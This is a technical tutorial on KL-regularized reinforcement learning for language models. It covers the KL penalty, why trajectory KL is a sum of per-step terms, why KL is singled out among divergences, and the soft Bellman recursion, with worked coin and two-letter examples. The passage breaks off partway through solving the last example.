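# The soft Bellman recursion and the additive KL budget in KL-regularized sequential control

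## Policies over sequences, the base policy and the KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward behaviour that increases it. The agent classically starts from nothing, but developers of language models start from a network that already writes fluent text, and they don't want training to damage it. They commonly penalize the model for departing from its starting behaviour, called the *base policy*, and measure the departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory.

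A language model acts in many small steps, and a slight departure from its base policy at any one of them may be hard to notice. If training slightly penalizes each departure, we can work out exactly how far the model can depart over a whole response, or over a task of thousands of steps, because the penalty for a sequence is the sum of the penalties for its steps. The same property lets us work out the best policy backward from the end of the sequence, using a softened version of Bellman's equation from the 1950s.

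### States, actions and trajectories

At each step an agent finds itself in a *state*, picks an *action*, collects a *reward* and moves to a new state. Its *policy*, written π, is the rule by which it picks: for every state, a probability for each available action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the terms with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, say 65°F. The actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. How fast the room warms or cools is up to the environment. After a day of this, the full record of temperatures and switchings is one *trajectory*, written τ, and its probability is a product:

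P(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

The π factors belong to the agent and the p factors to the environment. Retraining the agent changes only the π factors.

A language model fits this scheme well. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ramos, Alves and Martins, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus every token produced so far, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The action is the next token. The policy is the model itself, since the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. The transition is deterministic, because the new state is the old state with the new token added to the end. The episode stops when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. Since the state keeps all the text, it is the same as the history.

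When a model answers alone, the trajectory is then the whole response, and rewards usually arrive only when it is finished. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), every token before the end-of-sequence token earns zero, and the completed response gets its score at that last token. There is also no discounting, the practice, common elsewhere in reinforcement learning, of counting later rewards for less than earlier ones.

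The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, which is tiny for long responses. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. This is one reason to work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

Lambert uses a coarser description that treats the entire response as one action. The model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a score, and nothing it wrote affects the next prompt. This description and the step-by-step one give each response the same probability, so they give the same measure of how far a policy has moved from its base. The step-by-step description is useful for finding where in the response the policy moved, or when the model uses tools and has to read results that it did not write.

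### The KL divergence

Take a new policy π and a base policy π₀, each assigning probabilities to the same outcomes x. The KL divergence of the new policy from the base is

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / π₀(x) ),

with the sum running over all outcomes. In words: for each outcome, take the log of how many times likelier the new policy makes it, then average these logs, weighting each outcome by how often the *new* policy produces it. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The outcomes can be single actions or complete trajectories. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) applies the definition to trajectories, and the result is the *total KL*. The *per-step KL* compares the two distributions over the next action only, given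 the history so far.

A coin shows how the formula behaves. Let the base policy be a fair coin and the new policy a bent one that lands heads 90% of the time. Heads has become 1.8 times likelier and tails five times rarer, so

D = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

This number can be read as evidence, which is one of several interpretations collected in *Six and a Half Intuitions for KL Divergence*. Each toss of the bent coin gives an observer, on average, 0.368 nats of evidence that the coin is bent rather than fair. Evidence from separate tosses adds, so after eight tosses an observer who began undecided will typically hold odds of about nineteen to one that the coin is bent. Similarly, the KL divergence of a retrained model from its base measures how quickly a reader who knew both models could tell from the output which one produced it.

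The formula is not symmetric. With the roles swapped, so that the bent coin is the base and the fair coin is the new policy, the divergence is 0.511 nats. The two directions can differ by much more. A new policy that always lands heads diverges from a fair base by ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If instead the base always lands heads and the new policy is fair, the divergence is infinite, because the new policy lands tails half the time, and the zero probability the base gives tails is the denominator of the ratio inside the logarithm. A coin example in Bayes, Bits & Brains' *Entropy properties* also shows this.

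Because of this asymmetry, eliminating a rare behavior of the base policy adds little to the KL divergence, while making a rare behavior common can add a lot. A policy that never does what its base did 1% of the time, and keeps the relative probabilities of everything else, diverges from the base by about 0.01 nats. A policy that always picks a token to which the base gave a probability of one in a million adds ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, for that single choice. The divergence is seldom infinite with language models because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, they usually give every token in the vocabulary some probability, though the probability of a particular sequence may still be extremely small.

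Small divergences also add up over a sequence. A coin that lands heads 57% of the time is hard to tell from a fair one, and its divergence from the fair coin is only about 0.01 nats per toss. Over a thousand tosses, the divergence is roughly 10 nats. A sequence whose log-ratio equals this average of 10 nats is about 22,000 times more likely under the biased coin than under the fair one.

### Reward minus a charge for divergence

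With these pieces the training objective takes one line:

J(π) = E[R(τ)] − β · D(π‖π₀).

The first term is the expected total reward when the agent follows π. The second is the total KL from the base policy, multiplied by a *penalty coefficient* β, which is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. For a language model, both terms are also averages over the training prompts. If heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0, and β is 0.5, the fair coin scores 0.5, the 90% coin scores 0.9 − 0.184 = 0.716, and the coin that always lands heads scores 1 − 0.347 = 0.653. Going from 90% heads to 100% adds 0.1 to the expected reward but 0.163 to the penalty, so the agent scores higher if it sometimes lands tails.

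*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the idea to language models at OpenAI, included the KL penalty in the reward, which was the score of a response y to a prompt x minus β · ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). This term raises the reward for any response that is less likely under the new policy than under the base policy, because the log-ratio is then negative. The average of the log-ratio under the new policy is the KL divergence, which is never negative.

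KL regularization gives up some reward because the reward is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Ziegler and colleagues had no formula for a good continuation of a story, so they asked people to pick the best of four samples and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. They used as few as 5,000 of these comparisons for their style tasks, then trained the policy against the reward model for two million episodes. When all the comparisons come from the base model's own samples, the reward model gets no direct training on text that the base model would rarely write. If the policy drifts into such text, training will favor whatever the reward model overrates there. Lambert calls the reward signal in this kind of training "at best a proxy objective" and gives that as the reason it needs regularization, which means adding terms that restrain the optimizer.

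Ziegler and colleagues had another reason for using the KL term. They asked their labelers to judge only style, for instance whether a continuation was "positive and happy", and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. On this view, the base policy is not only safe to stay near but also holds a good deal of information, missing from the reward, about what people want from a piece of text. They also note that the term acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for keeping some variety in its output.

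The KL penalty is therefore justified only to the extent that the reward is unreliable. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code with tests, many developers now omit the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among recent models trained without a KL penalty toward a reference model, and attributes the change to checkable rewards being much harder to over-optimize than learned ones. Ramos and colleagues set the coefficient on their reference model to zero, partly to save memory and computation, and instead penalize their small student model for diverging from a larger, stronger teacher. The algebra is the same, but this penalty pulls the student toward better behaviour, whereas a penalty for diverging from its own earlier self would only hold it back. The KL divergence from the starting model is still meaningful in a run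 that does not penalize it. Lambert shows the log of one such run, in which the divergence climbs and then fluctuates while the reward keeps rising.

### A price and a limit

There are two ways to limit this divergence. A *penalty* deducts from the reward for each nat, so the agent may diverge as far as it likes, provided each nat gains at least as much reward as the penalty deducts. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes β as the parameter that "prices movement away from the reference distribution". A *KL budget* limits the total number of nats, and the agent gets as much reward as it can within that limit.

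If the coin's reward for heads rises from 1 to 10 and β stays at 0.5, the agent lands heads almost every time, and its divergence rises to nearly the full 0.693 nats. Under a fixed budget of 0.368 nats, it would stay at 90% heads whatever the size of the reward. The effect of β therefore depends on the scale of the reward, and a β from one project means little in another unless the rewards are comparable. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the base model's samples. Their β of 0.1 for summarizing news articles thus subtracted a tenth of a standard deviation of reward per nat of divergence. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used a β of 0.03.

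A fixed β did not produce a predictable amount of divergence. Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended with quite different KL, which made them hard to compare. Some experiments therefore used a target KL, with a controller that raised β when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below, by at most 2% per update. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. These were targets rather than ceilings, but the two have nearly the same effect when more divergence would still increase reward. Ten nats over a 24-token continuation is about 0.42 nats per token, slightly more than the KL divergence of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time from a fair coin.

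### The ordinary Bellman equation

Finding the best policy is a separate problem from stating what "best" means, and comparing all possible sequences of decisions is hopeless. With the 50,257-token vocabulary that Ziegler and colleagues used, there are more than 10¹¹² different continuations of 24 tokens. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, observed that an agent never needs the whole sequence in advance, only a rule for what to do in its current state, and that whatever its first decision is, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal from the state that results. Let V*(s) stand for the highest expected total reward obtainable from state s onward. Then, in the modern notation of textbooks such as Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, and without discounting,

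V*(s) = maxₐ E[ r + V*(s′) ],

where r is the immediate reward for action a, s′ is the state that follows, and the average runs over whatever chance there is in the environment. One solves it from the end. At the last step V* is simply the best available reward; at the step before, it is the best sum of immediate reward and a V* that is already known; and so on back to the start. An action that pays 1 now and leads to a state worth 3 beats an action that pays 2 and leads to a state worth 1. In Bellman's own first example the only payoff depends on the final state, much as a language model's score depends on the finished response. For text the state is the entire history, so a full table of values is out of reach and training has to make do with estimates, but the equation still fixes what a correct estimate would be. The maximum in it takes no account of the base policy. If one token is better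 than the rest by a hair, the optimal policy picks it every time, even where the base policy would have picked it once in a million and the divergence at that one step is 13.8 nats.

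## Why the KL divergence of a whole trajectory is a sum over steps

Bellman's equation deals with one decision at a time, while the KL penalty in J compares whole trajectories. An agent can work backward with the penalty included only if the divergence splits into one term per step. By the *chain rule*, the total KL is exactly the sum of the per-step KLs, each averaged over the histories that the new policy produces.

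### The proof

Let hₜ stand for the history at step t, meaning every state and action up to and including the current state sₜ. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, let the policy depend on this whole history, and a trajectory's probability still factors into a product. Under the new policy and the base policy the products are

P(τ) = p(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ|hₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

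P₀(τ) = p(s₀) · ∏ₜ π₀(aₜ|hₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ).

Retraining the agent leaves its environment alone, so both products contain the same p factors. These cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns what remains into a sum:

ln( P(τ) / P₀(τ) ) = Σₜ ln( π(aₜ|hₜ) / π₀(aₜ|hₜ) ).

Now average both sides over trajectories that the new policy generates. The left side becomes the total KL, by definition. On the right, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the terms depend on one another:

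D(π‖π₀) = Σₜ E_π[ ln( π(aₜ|hₜ) / π₀(aₜ|hₜ) ) ].

The last move is to take the average for each step in two stages, first over the action with the history held fixed, then over histories. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, write out this proof for language models and cite the tower property here, another name for the law of total expectation. With the history fixed, the average log-ratio of the next action under the new policy is the per-step KL. So

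D(π‖π₀) = Σₜ E_{hₜ∼π}[ D( π(·|hₜ) ‖ π₀(·|hₜ) ) ].

The equality is exact, and the steps need not be independent. If the new policy sometimes takes an action that the base policy never would, both sides are infinite.

The base policy may also ignore part of the history. Tirumala and colleagues trained simulated robots with a base policy that received only some features, such as joint positions and velocities, while the policy being trained received all of them. Their objective discounts later steps, so its sum of per-step KL divergences is generally smaller than the KL divergence between the two trajectory distributions, which equals the undiscounted sum.

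The environment drops out of the log-ratio but still influences the average, because it affects which histories occur. Suppose a customer-service agent behaves exactly like its base policy except when a payment fails, where its per-step KL is 2 nats. If one conversation in a hundred includes a single failed payment and the rest include none, the total KL is 0.02 nats per conversation. If a bank outage raises that share to half of conversations, the total rises to 1 nat, though neither policy has changed. An agent's total KL in another environment can therefore be quite different from the total measured in training.

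### Responses of random length

The proof sums over a fixed number of steps, but a language model's responses vary in length. Zhao and colleagues therefore include the end-of-sequence token in the vocabulary, so that stopping is an action like any other. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) treat every finished response as continuing forever with more end-of-sequence tokens. Both models give these extra tokens a probability of 1, so each adds ln 1 = 0 to the log-ratio. All responses then have the same infinite length, and the sum still gives the right total, provided that responses end with probability 1. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) uses an equivalent notation, in which the sum runs up to a random length T and the expectation is also taken over T.

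The choice to stop or go on can carry the whole divergence. Take a base model that stops with probability 1/10 at every position, and a new model that stops with probability 1/20 but otherwise writes the same words with the same relative probabilities. At each position the per-step KL is

0.05 · ln(0.05/0.10) + 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.0167 nats.

The new model makes twenty such decisions per response on average, and the base model makes ten. The sum uses the new model's average, so the total is 20 × 0.0167 = 0.334 nats. Comparing the two distributions over lengths directly gives the same figure. A length limit set by the developer adds no term, because it cuts off both models at the same point and so cancels as part of the environment.

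### An example with two letters

Suppose a base policy picks A or B twice, with equal probability each time, so that each of the four strings has probability 1/4. Rewarding BB under a KL penalty can produce a new policy that generates BB with probability 5/8 and each of the other strings with probability 1/8.

| String | Base | New | Log-ratio, first letter | Log-ratio, second letter | Log-ratio, whole string |
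|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1/4 | 1/8 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| AB | 1/4 | 1/8 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| BA | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.41 | −1.10 | −0.69 |
| BB | 1/4 | 5/8 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The KL divergence between the string distributions is the average of the last column under the new policy:

5/8 · ln 2.5 + 3/8 · ln 0.5 = 0.573 − 0.260 = 0.313 nats.

For the step-by-step account, begin with the first letter. The new policy starts with B three times in four, and moving from an even choice to 3/4 costs 0.75 · ln 1.5 + 0.25 · ln 0.5 = 0.131 nats. After a B, it writes a second B with probability (5/8)/(3/4) = 5/6, which costs 5/6 · ln(5/3) + 1/6 · ln(1/3) = 0.243 nats. After an A, both letters are still equally likely and the cost is zero. Since the new policy reaches the history B three-quarters of the time, the total is

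0.131 + 0.75 × 0.243 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.313 nats.

Amini and colleagues quote a theorem by Malagutti and others that states the same decomposition for any language model. The total KL divergence is a sum over every possible prefix, including the empty one. Each term is the probability that the new model's response begins with that prefix, multiplied by the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions after it. Here the prefixes that matter are the empty one, with probability 1, A, with probability 1/4, and B, with probability 3/4.

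In the table, a string sampled from the new policy has a log-ratio of −0.69 three-eighths of the time, so an estimate from a few samples can be negative even though the divergence can't. With the chain rule, we can instead sample a string and add up the exact KL at each step, rather than the log-ratios of the sampled letters. A string that starts with B then yields 0.373 nats (0.131 + 0.243, with each part rounded), and one that starts with A yields 0.131. The average is still 0.313, no sample is negative, and the standard deviation falls from 0.78 to 0.11.

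Amini and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model that they had tuned to write positive film reviews. Both methods gave an average of 6.76 nats, but with one sample per prompt the standard deviation was 0.11 instead of 0.16. The extra computation is modest, because the model already produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary as it writes. (The gradient of the sum, which training needs, raises further difficulties.)

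### Reading the sum correctly

The average must be taken over histories from the new policy, but it is easy to use histories from the base policy by mistake. In the two-letter example, measuring the divergence on text sampled from the base policy would give the history B a weight of one half. The total would then be 0.131 + 0.5 × 0.243 = 0.252 nats, which is too low by a fifth. The error is systematic in a case like this one, because the new policy more often reaches the history where it differs most from the base policy.

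The KL divergence in the opposite direction, D(π₀‖π), averages over the base policy's histories, but its per-step terms change direction too. The first letter contributes 0.144 nats and the second contributes 0.294 nats after B, weighted by one half, for a total of 0.291 nats. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers can mix the two choices, for instance by using one model's histories with the other direction's per-step terms. The result may be a usable training loss, but it is no longer a KL divergence between distributions over responses.

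The experiments compared all four combinations for training a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to imitate larger Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. Using the small model's own histories instead of the larger models' raised its average accuracy by 1.8 points, and by 3.55 points when training covered up to 4,096 tokens. The source of the histories therefore matters in practice, though these experiments concern imitation of a teacher and provide little evidence about the best penalty for reinforcement learning.

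An early choice also affects how much later steps add to the divergence. If the new policy started with B 90% of the time and behaved as before at the second letter, the second letter's contribution would rise from 0.75 × 0.243 = 0.182 to 0.9 × 0.243 = 0.218 nats. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) meet the same effect in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, where they alter a model's output by adding vectors to its activations. Each vector directly changes the distribution of the current token and, through that token, the prefixes from which the model continues. Two policies that differ at only one position can therefore diverge from a third policy, the base, by different amounts at every later position.

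The per-step divergences need not be equal either. In the example, the divergence at the second letter is 0.243 nats after B and zero after A. For a more extreme case, suppose a model always opens with a word that its base model opens with once in a hundred responses, then continues exactly as the base would. The divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats at the first token and zero at all the others. Averaged over a 460-token response, that is 0.01 nats per token, but no token has that divergence. The chain rule constrains only the sum, so the same total can come from one large change or hundreds of small ones.

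A small average KL per step can add up to a large total, as it does over a thousand tosses of the coin that lands heads 57% of the time. An agent that generates 100,000 tokens at 0.001 nats each reaches 100 nats. When a developer reports a KL figure, it helps to check whether it is per token or per response, since the two can differ by a factor of thousands.

### Grouping by meaning and re-dividing into steps

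Users of a language model usually care about what a response means or does, and many different strings can mean the same thing. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, study agents in which a program turns the model's text output into actions. For example, a block of JSON and a line written as a function call may both trigger the same database query. They compute the probability of an action by adding up the probabilities of all outputs that the program decodes into it.

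Grouping responses by meaning can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. We can prove this with the chain rule by treating each response as a choice of meaning followed by a choice of wording. The total KL is then the divergence between the distributions over meanings, plus the average divergence between the distributions over wordings given the meaning. The wording term can't be negative, so the divergence over meanings is at most the total. This is a case of a general principle called data processing, which Balsubramani (2026) describes in *All you need is log* as the requirement that transforming data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart.

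How much the divergence falls depends on what information the grouping discards. Suppose a base model says "yes" and "yeah" equally often to express agreement, and a retrained model always says "yes". The divergence between the models is 0.693 nats over strings and zero over meanings. In the two-letter example, a reader who only counts the Bs would merge AB with BA. The divergence would stay at 0.313 nats, because both strings became half as likely and merging them loses no information about the change. A reader who looks only at the first letter would merge BA, which became rarer, with BB, which became more common, and the divergence would drop to 0.131 nats.

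Limiting the KL divergence over strings to 5 nats therefore also limits the divergence over meanings to 5 nats, so the string limit is the more conservative one. However, the policy may use some of its 5 nats on unrequested changes of style.

The divergence over meanings also depends on the software around the model. A strict parser might reject one of two formats that a lenient parser accepts as equivalent. The way the software presents a task can also change the model's actions. When Mu and colleagues reversed the order of the fields in a trained web agent's observations, without changing their contents, the agent's most probable action changed in 52% of states, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. The policy over actions changed even though the weights were fixed, so a divergence over actions depends on both the model and its software.

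Dividing strings into different steps doesn't change the total KL divergence, because it merges no strings. The total is 0.313 nats whether we treat the two letters as two steps or the whole string as a single choice among four options. The same is true of a response divided into tokens, words or sentences, as long as each division recovers exactly the same set of strings. Nats per token is therefore a poor unit for comparing models with different vocabularies, since a tokenizer that cuts text into twice as many pieces halves the average per piece without changing the total.

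A model can often produce the same text with several different token sequences, for example by writing a word as one token or as two fragments. Comparing models by their visible text requires grouping those sequences, so the resulting divergence may be somewhat lower than the divergence over token sequences.

### Why KL, and not some other measure

Many other formulas measure how far one distribution lies from another, and one might hope that some of them split over steps just as well. Leinster (2017), in *A short characterization of relative entropy*, proves that none does, up to a choice of unit. (Relative entropy is another name for KL divergence.) Let I(p‖r) be any real-valued measure of the distance of a distribution p from a base r, defined for finite sets of outcomes whenever p gives zero probability to everything that r does. The theorem has four conditions:

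- With p fixed, I is a measurable function of r. This is a very weak form of regularity that rules out only pathological functions.
- Relabelling the outcomes in the same way in both distributions leaves I unchanged.
- I(p‖p) = 0 for every p.
- I obeys the chain rule. When an outcome arises in two stages, I for the whole equals I for the first stage plus the average of I for the second, weighted by the first-stage probabilities under p.

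Any I that meets all four conditions is a constant multiple of the KL divergence. If we also require distances to be positive, the constant only sets the unit, such as nats or bits.

Let L(α) be the divergence of a distribution that makes an outcome certain from a base distribution that gave it probability α. An event of probability αβ can happen in two stages, the first with probability α and the second with probability β given the first, so the chain rule requires L(αβ) = L(α) + L(β). If L is measurable, the only solutions are multiples of the logarithm, and in nats L(α) = −ln α.

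Now take the coin that lands heads 90% of the time and a fair base coin, and pretend not to know the distance I between them. Attach an extra mark to some tosses. Under the base, let heads with a mark have probability 0.45, tails with a mark 0.05, and let unmarked tosses make up the rest. Under the new distribution every toss has a mark, and 90% are heads. There are two ways to compute the distance between these enlarged distributions:

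- Draw the mark first. The base marks half of all tosses, so the mark costs ln 2 = 0.693. Among marked tosses the base also has 90% heads, so the second stage costs nothing.
- Draw the face first, at the unknown cost I. The base marks 90% of heads and 10% of tails, so the mark then costs −ln 0.9 = 0.105 after heads and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 after tails, for an average of 0.325.

The answers must agree, so I = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. This is the KL divergence, calculated without using its formula. Leinster's general proof uses the same construction, which he adapted from earlier work by Baez and Fritz.

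The theorem fails without the condition I(p‖p) = 0. The cross-entropy Σ p · ln(1/r) satisfies the other three conditions, but when r is a fair coin it equals 0.693 for every p, including p = r. Leinster's regularity condition is weaker than those in some earlier characterizations. Hobson, for example, assumed continuity in both distributions and an additional monotonicity condition. *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2026) gives a complete system of rules for deriving KL divergences between random processes drawn as diagrams, and a form of the chain rule is central to it.

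The full chain rule covers steps that depend on earlier ones, and more measures qualify if the rule only has to hold for independent steps. In *A Complete Characterization of Tensorizable f-divergences*, Cruz, Calmon and Yu (2026) consider f-divergences, which average some convex function f of the probability ratio p/r under the base r, with f(1) = 0. They show that if the divergence of two independent parts taken together depends only on the divergences d₁ and d₂ of the parts, it must equal d₁ + d₂ + γ·d₁·d₂ for some constant γ. Plain addition (γ = 0) holds only for the KL divergence, its reverse, and sums of the two with non-negative weights. For all other γ, the divergences that qualify form a family called power divergences. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, follows no such rule.

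The sum of the KL and the reverse KL adds up over steps when the steps are independent, but not when the second step depends on the first. In the two-letter example, the sum for the whole trajectory is 0.313 + 0.291 = 0.604. It is 0.275 at the first letter and 0.536 at the second letter after B. Weighting the second value by the new policy's probability of B, 3/4, gives a total of 0.677, and weighting it by the base policy's probability, 1/2, gives 0.543. Neither total equals 0.604 because the KL averages over the new policy's histories and the reverse KL averages over the base policy's.

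Beyond the f-divergences, the Rényi divergences also add over independent parts. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) shows that every additive divergence that satisfies the data-processing inequality, and is finite when the probability ratios are bounded, is a weighted mixture of Rényi divergences. KL is one member of this family, and the log of the largest probability ratio, which a density-ratio cap limits, is another. So additivity over independent steps does not single out KL.

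Chi-squared divergence, one of the power divergences, shows what goes wrong for the purposes of control. It is the average of the squared ratio under the base, minus one:

χ² = Σ r · (p/r)² − 1.

For two independent steps the ratio is a product, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Hence

1 + χ² = (1 + χ₁²) · (1 + χ₂²), or χ² = χ₁² + χ₂² + χ₁²·χ₂².

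For the 90% coin, the χ² divergence of one toss is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² − 1 = 0.64. For eight tosses it is 1.64⁸ − 1, or about 51, whereas adding the eight single-toss values would give 5.12. The KL divergence does add, so eight tosses give eight times 0.368, or 2.94 nats. The logarithm of 1 + χ² also adds over independent steps and is the Rényi divergence of order 2, as Balsubramani notes.

When steps depend on each other, Leinster's paper gives the corresponding rule for χ². A history that the new policy reaches with probability w and the base policy with probability w₀ gets the weight w²/w₀ instead of w. In the two-letter example, χ² is 0.25 for the first letter and 0.444 for the second letter after B. The weight on B is 0.75²/0.5 = 1.125, and 0.25 + 1.125 × 0.444 = 0.75, which matches the direct calculation. This weight is the new policy's probability of reaching B, 0.75, times 1.5,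 the factor by which training made B more likely, so it can exceed 1 and is not itself a probability. The χ² penalty for the next action therefore depends on how unusual the agent's history was under the base policy, whereas the KL penalty at a given history depends only on the two distributions over the next action.

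## The soft Bellman recursion, step by step

With a KL penalty, a softer operation replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation. We derive it by solving the problem for a single choice, and the chain rule for KL divergence lets us apply it at every step of a trajectory.

### A single choice

Suppose an agent chooses once among outcomes x with rewards r(x), and the penalty is β per nat of divergence from a base distribution π₀. We want the distribution π that maximizes

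J(π) = Σ π(x) · r(x) − β · D(π‖π₀).

The answer is the *tilted distribution*, which multiplies each base probability by exp(r(x)/β) and then normalizes:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

To prove it, take the logarithm of the first formula and solve for the reward, which gives r(x) = β ln Z + β ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)). Put this into J(π). The π₀ terms cancel, leaving

J(π) = β ln Z − β · D(π‖π*).

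The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*. So the tilted distribution π* is the unique optimum, and its value is β ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the base distribution. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) derives the same solution with Lagrange multipliers and uses the rewritten objective to compare other policies with π*.

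The rewritten objective also gives the exact loss from choosing any distribution other than the best one. With a fair base coin, a reward of 1 for heads and β = 0.5, the coin that lands heads 90% of the time scored 0.716. Multiplying the base probability of heads by e² ≈ 7.39 and then normalizing gives the best coin, which lands heads 88.1% of the time and scores 0.5 · ln 4.19 = 0.717. The 90% coin has a KL divergence of 0.002 nats from the best coin and loses about 0.001. The fair coin has a divergence of 0.434 nats and loses 0.217.

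Tilting can't create an outcome that the base policy never produces, because it only multiplies base probabilities. Adding the same constant to every reward raises the value by that constant and doesn't change the distribution. Two outcomes with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. If a base model solves a problem by algebra eight times as often as by geometry, and both methods earn full marks, the tilted policy still uses algebra eight times as often.

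Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, contrast this with self-distillation, which has no such guarantee. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given a correct solution and scores the model's own attempts token by token. The best policy for that objective reweights each response by how much more probable the solution makes it, which tends to favor attempts that resemble common solutions. On a toy problem with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, reinforcement learning with any positive KL penalty kept both regions, while self-distillation collapsed into one at every penalty they tried.

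### Working backward from the end

For a sequence, let the *soft value* V(h) be the best achievable expected future reward minus β times the future KL, starting from history h. Once the episode is over, V = 0. At every earlier history, the *soft Bellman recursion* is

Q(h,a) = r(h,a) + E[V(h′)]

V(h) = β ln Σₐ π₀(a|h) · exp(Q(h,a)/β)

π*(a|h) = π₀(a|h) · exp((Q(h,a) − V(h))/β),

where h′ is the history that follows action a, and the expectation covers any chance in the environment. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, call this a classical result and trace it to work by Ziebart and others in 2008. The first line is the same as in the ordinary Bellman equation. The second replaces the maximum with β times the log of a base-policy average.

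The proof goes backward. At the last step the agent faces a single choice with reward r, so the one-step solution applies directly. Now take an earlier history h, and suppose we already know V at every history that can follow it. By the chain rule, the objective from h onward is

Σₐ π(a|h) · ( r(h,a) + E[J(h′)] ) − β · D(π(·|h)‖π₀(·|h)),

where J(h′) is the expected reward minus penalty from h′ onward. The agent's later choices affect this expression only through J(h′). The agent also has a separate distribution to choose at each history, so it can reach the maximum, V(h′), at all of them at once. Replacing J(h′) with V(h′) leaves a single choice in which action a has reward Q(h,a), and the one-step solution supplies the second and third lines of the recursion.

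This argument works because the KL penalty from h′ onward is the same however the agent got there, which isn't true of a χ² penalty.

The formula for the loss from a suboptimal policy carries over as well. At each history, a policy loses β times its KL divergence from π*. Averaged over the histories that the policy reaches, these losses add up by the chain rule to

J(π) = V(h₀) − β · D(π‖π*),

where h₀ is the starting history and the divergence is now between distributions over whole trajectories.

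Papers define Q differently. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) includes the term β ln π₀(a|h) in Q, so V is β times the log of a plain sum of exponentials rather than of a weighted average. V and the policy are the same in both conventions.

### From step policies to whole trajectories

If we treat a whole trajectory as a single choice, the one-step solution gives the tilted distribution P₀(τ) · exp(R(τ)/β)/Z, where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. When transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, an agent that follows the recursion produces exactly this distribution.

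To see why, write hₜ₊₁ for the history that follows action aₜ. There is no chance left to average over, so Q(hₜ,aₜ) = rₜ + V(hₜ₊₁), and the policy at step t is

π*(aₜ|hₜ) = π₀(aₜ|hₜ) · exp((rₜ + V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ))/β).

Multiply these over all steps. The π₀ factors give P₀(τ), and the rewards add up to R(τ). Each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final V, which is zero, and V(h₀) remain:

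P*(τ) = P₀(τ) · exp((R(τ) − V(h₀))/β).

Probabilities must sum to 1, so exp(V(h₀)/β) must equal Z, and the two distributions are the same. With random transitions, Q contains an average of V over possible next states, and the intermediate terms generally no longer cancel. Discounting also prevents this cancellation.

When a language model answers alone, its transitions are deterministic. If it has the right V for each prefix, it can therefore sample from the tilted distribution over complete responses one token at a time, without comparing complete responses.

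### The two-letter example, solved

The previous section compared two policies. The base policy picks A or B with equal probability at each of two steps, and the new policy generates BB with probability 5/8. The new policy is the solution when β = 1, BB has reward ln 5 ≈ 1.609, and the other three strings have reward 0.

Start with the second letter. After an A, no reward is possible, so Q is zero for both letters and V = ln(½ · 1 + ½ · 1) = 0. The policy there stays even. After a B, the second letter earns ln 5 if it is B and 0 if it is A, so

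V = ln(½ · 5 + ½ · 1) = ln 3,

and the agent picks B with probability ½ · 5/3 = 5/6.

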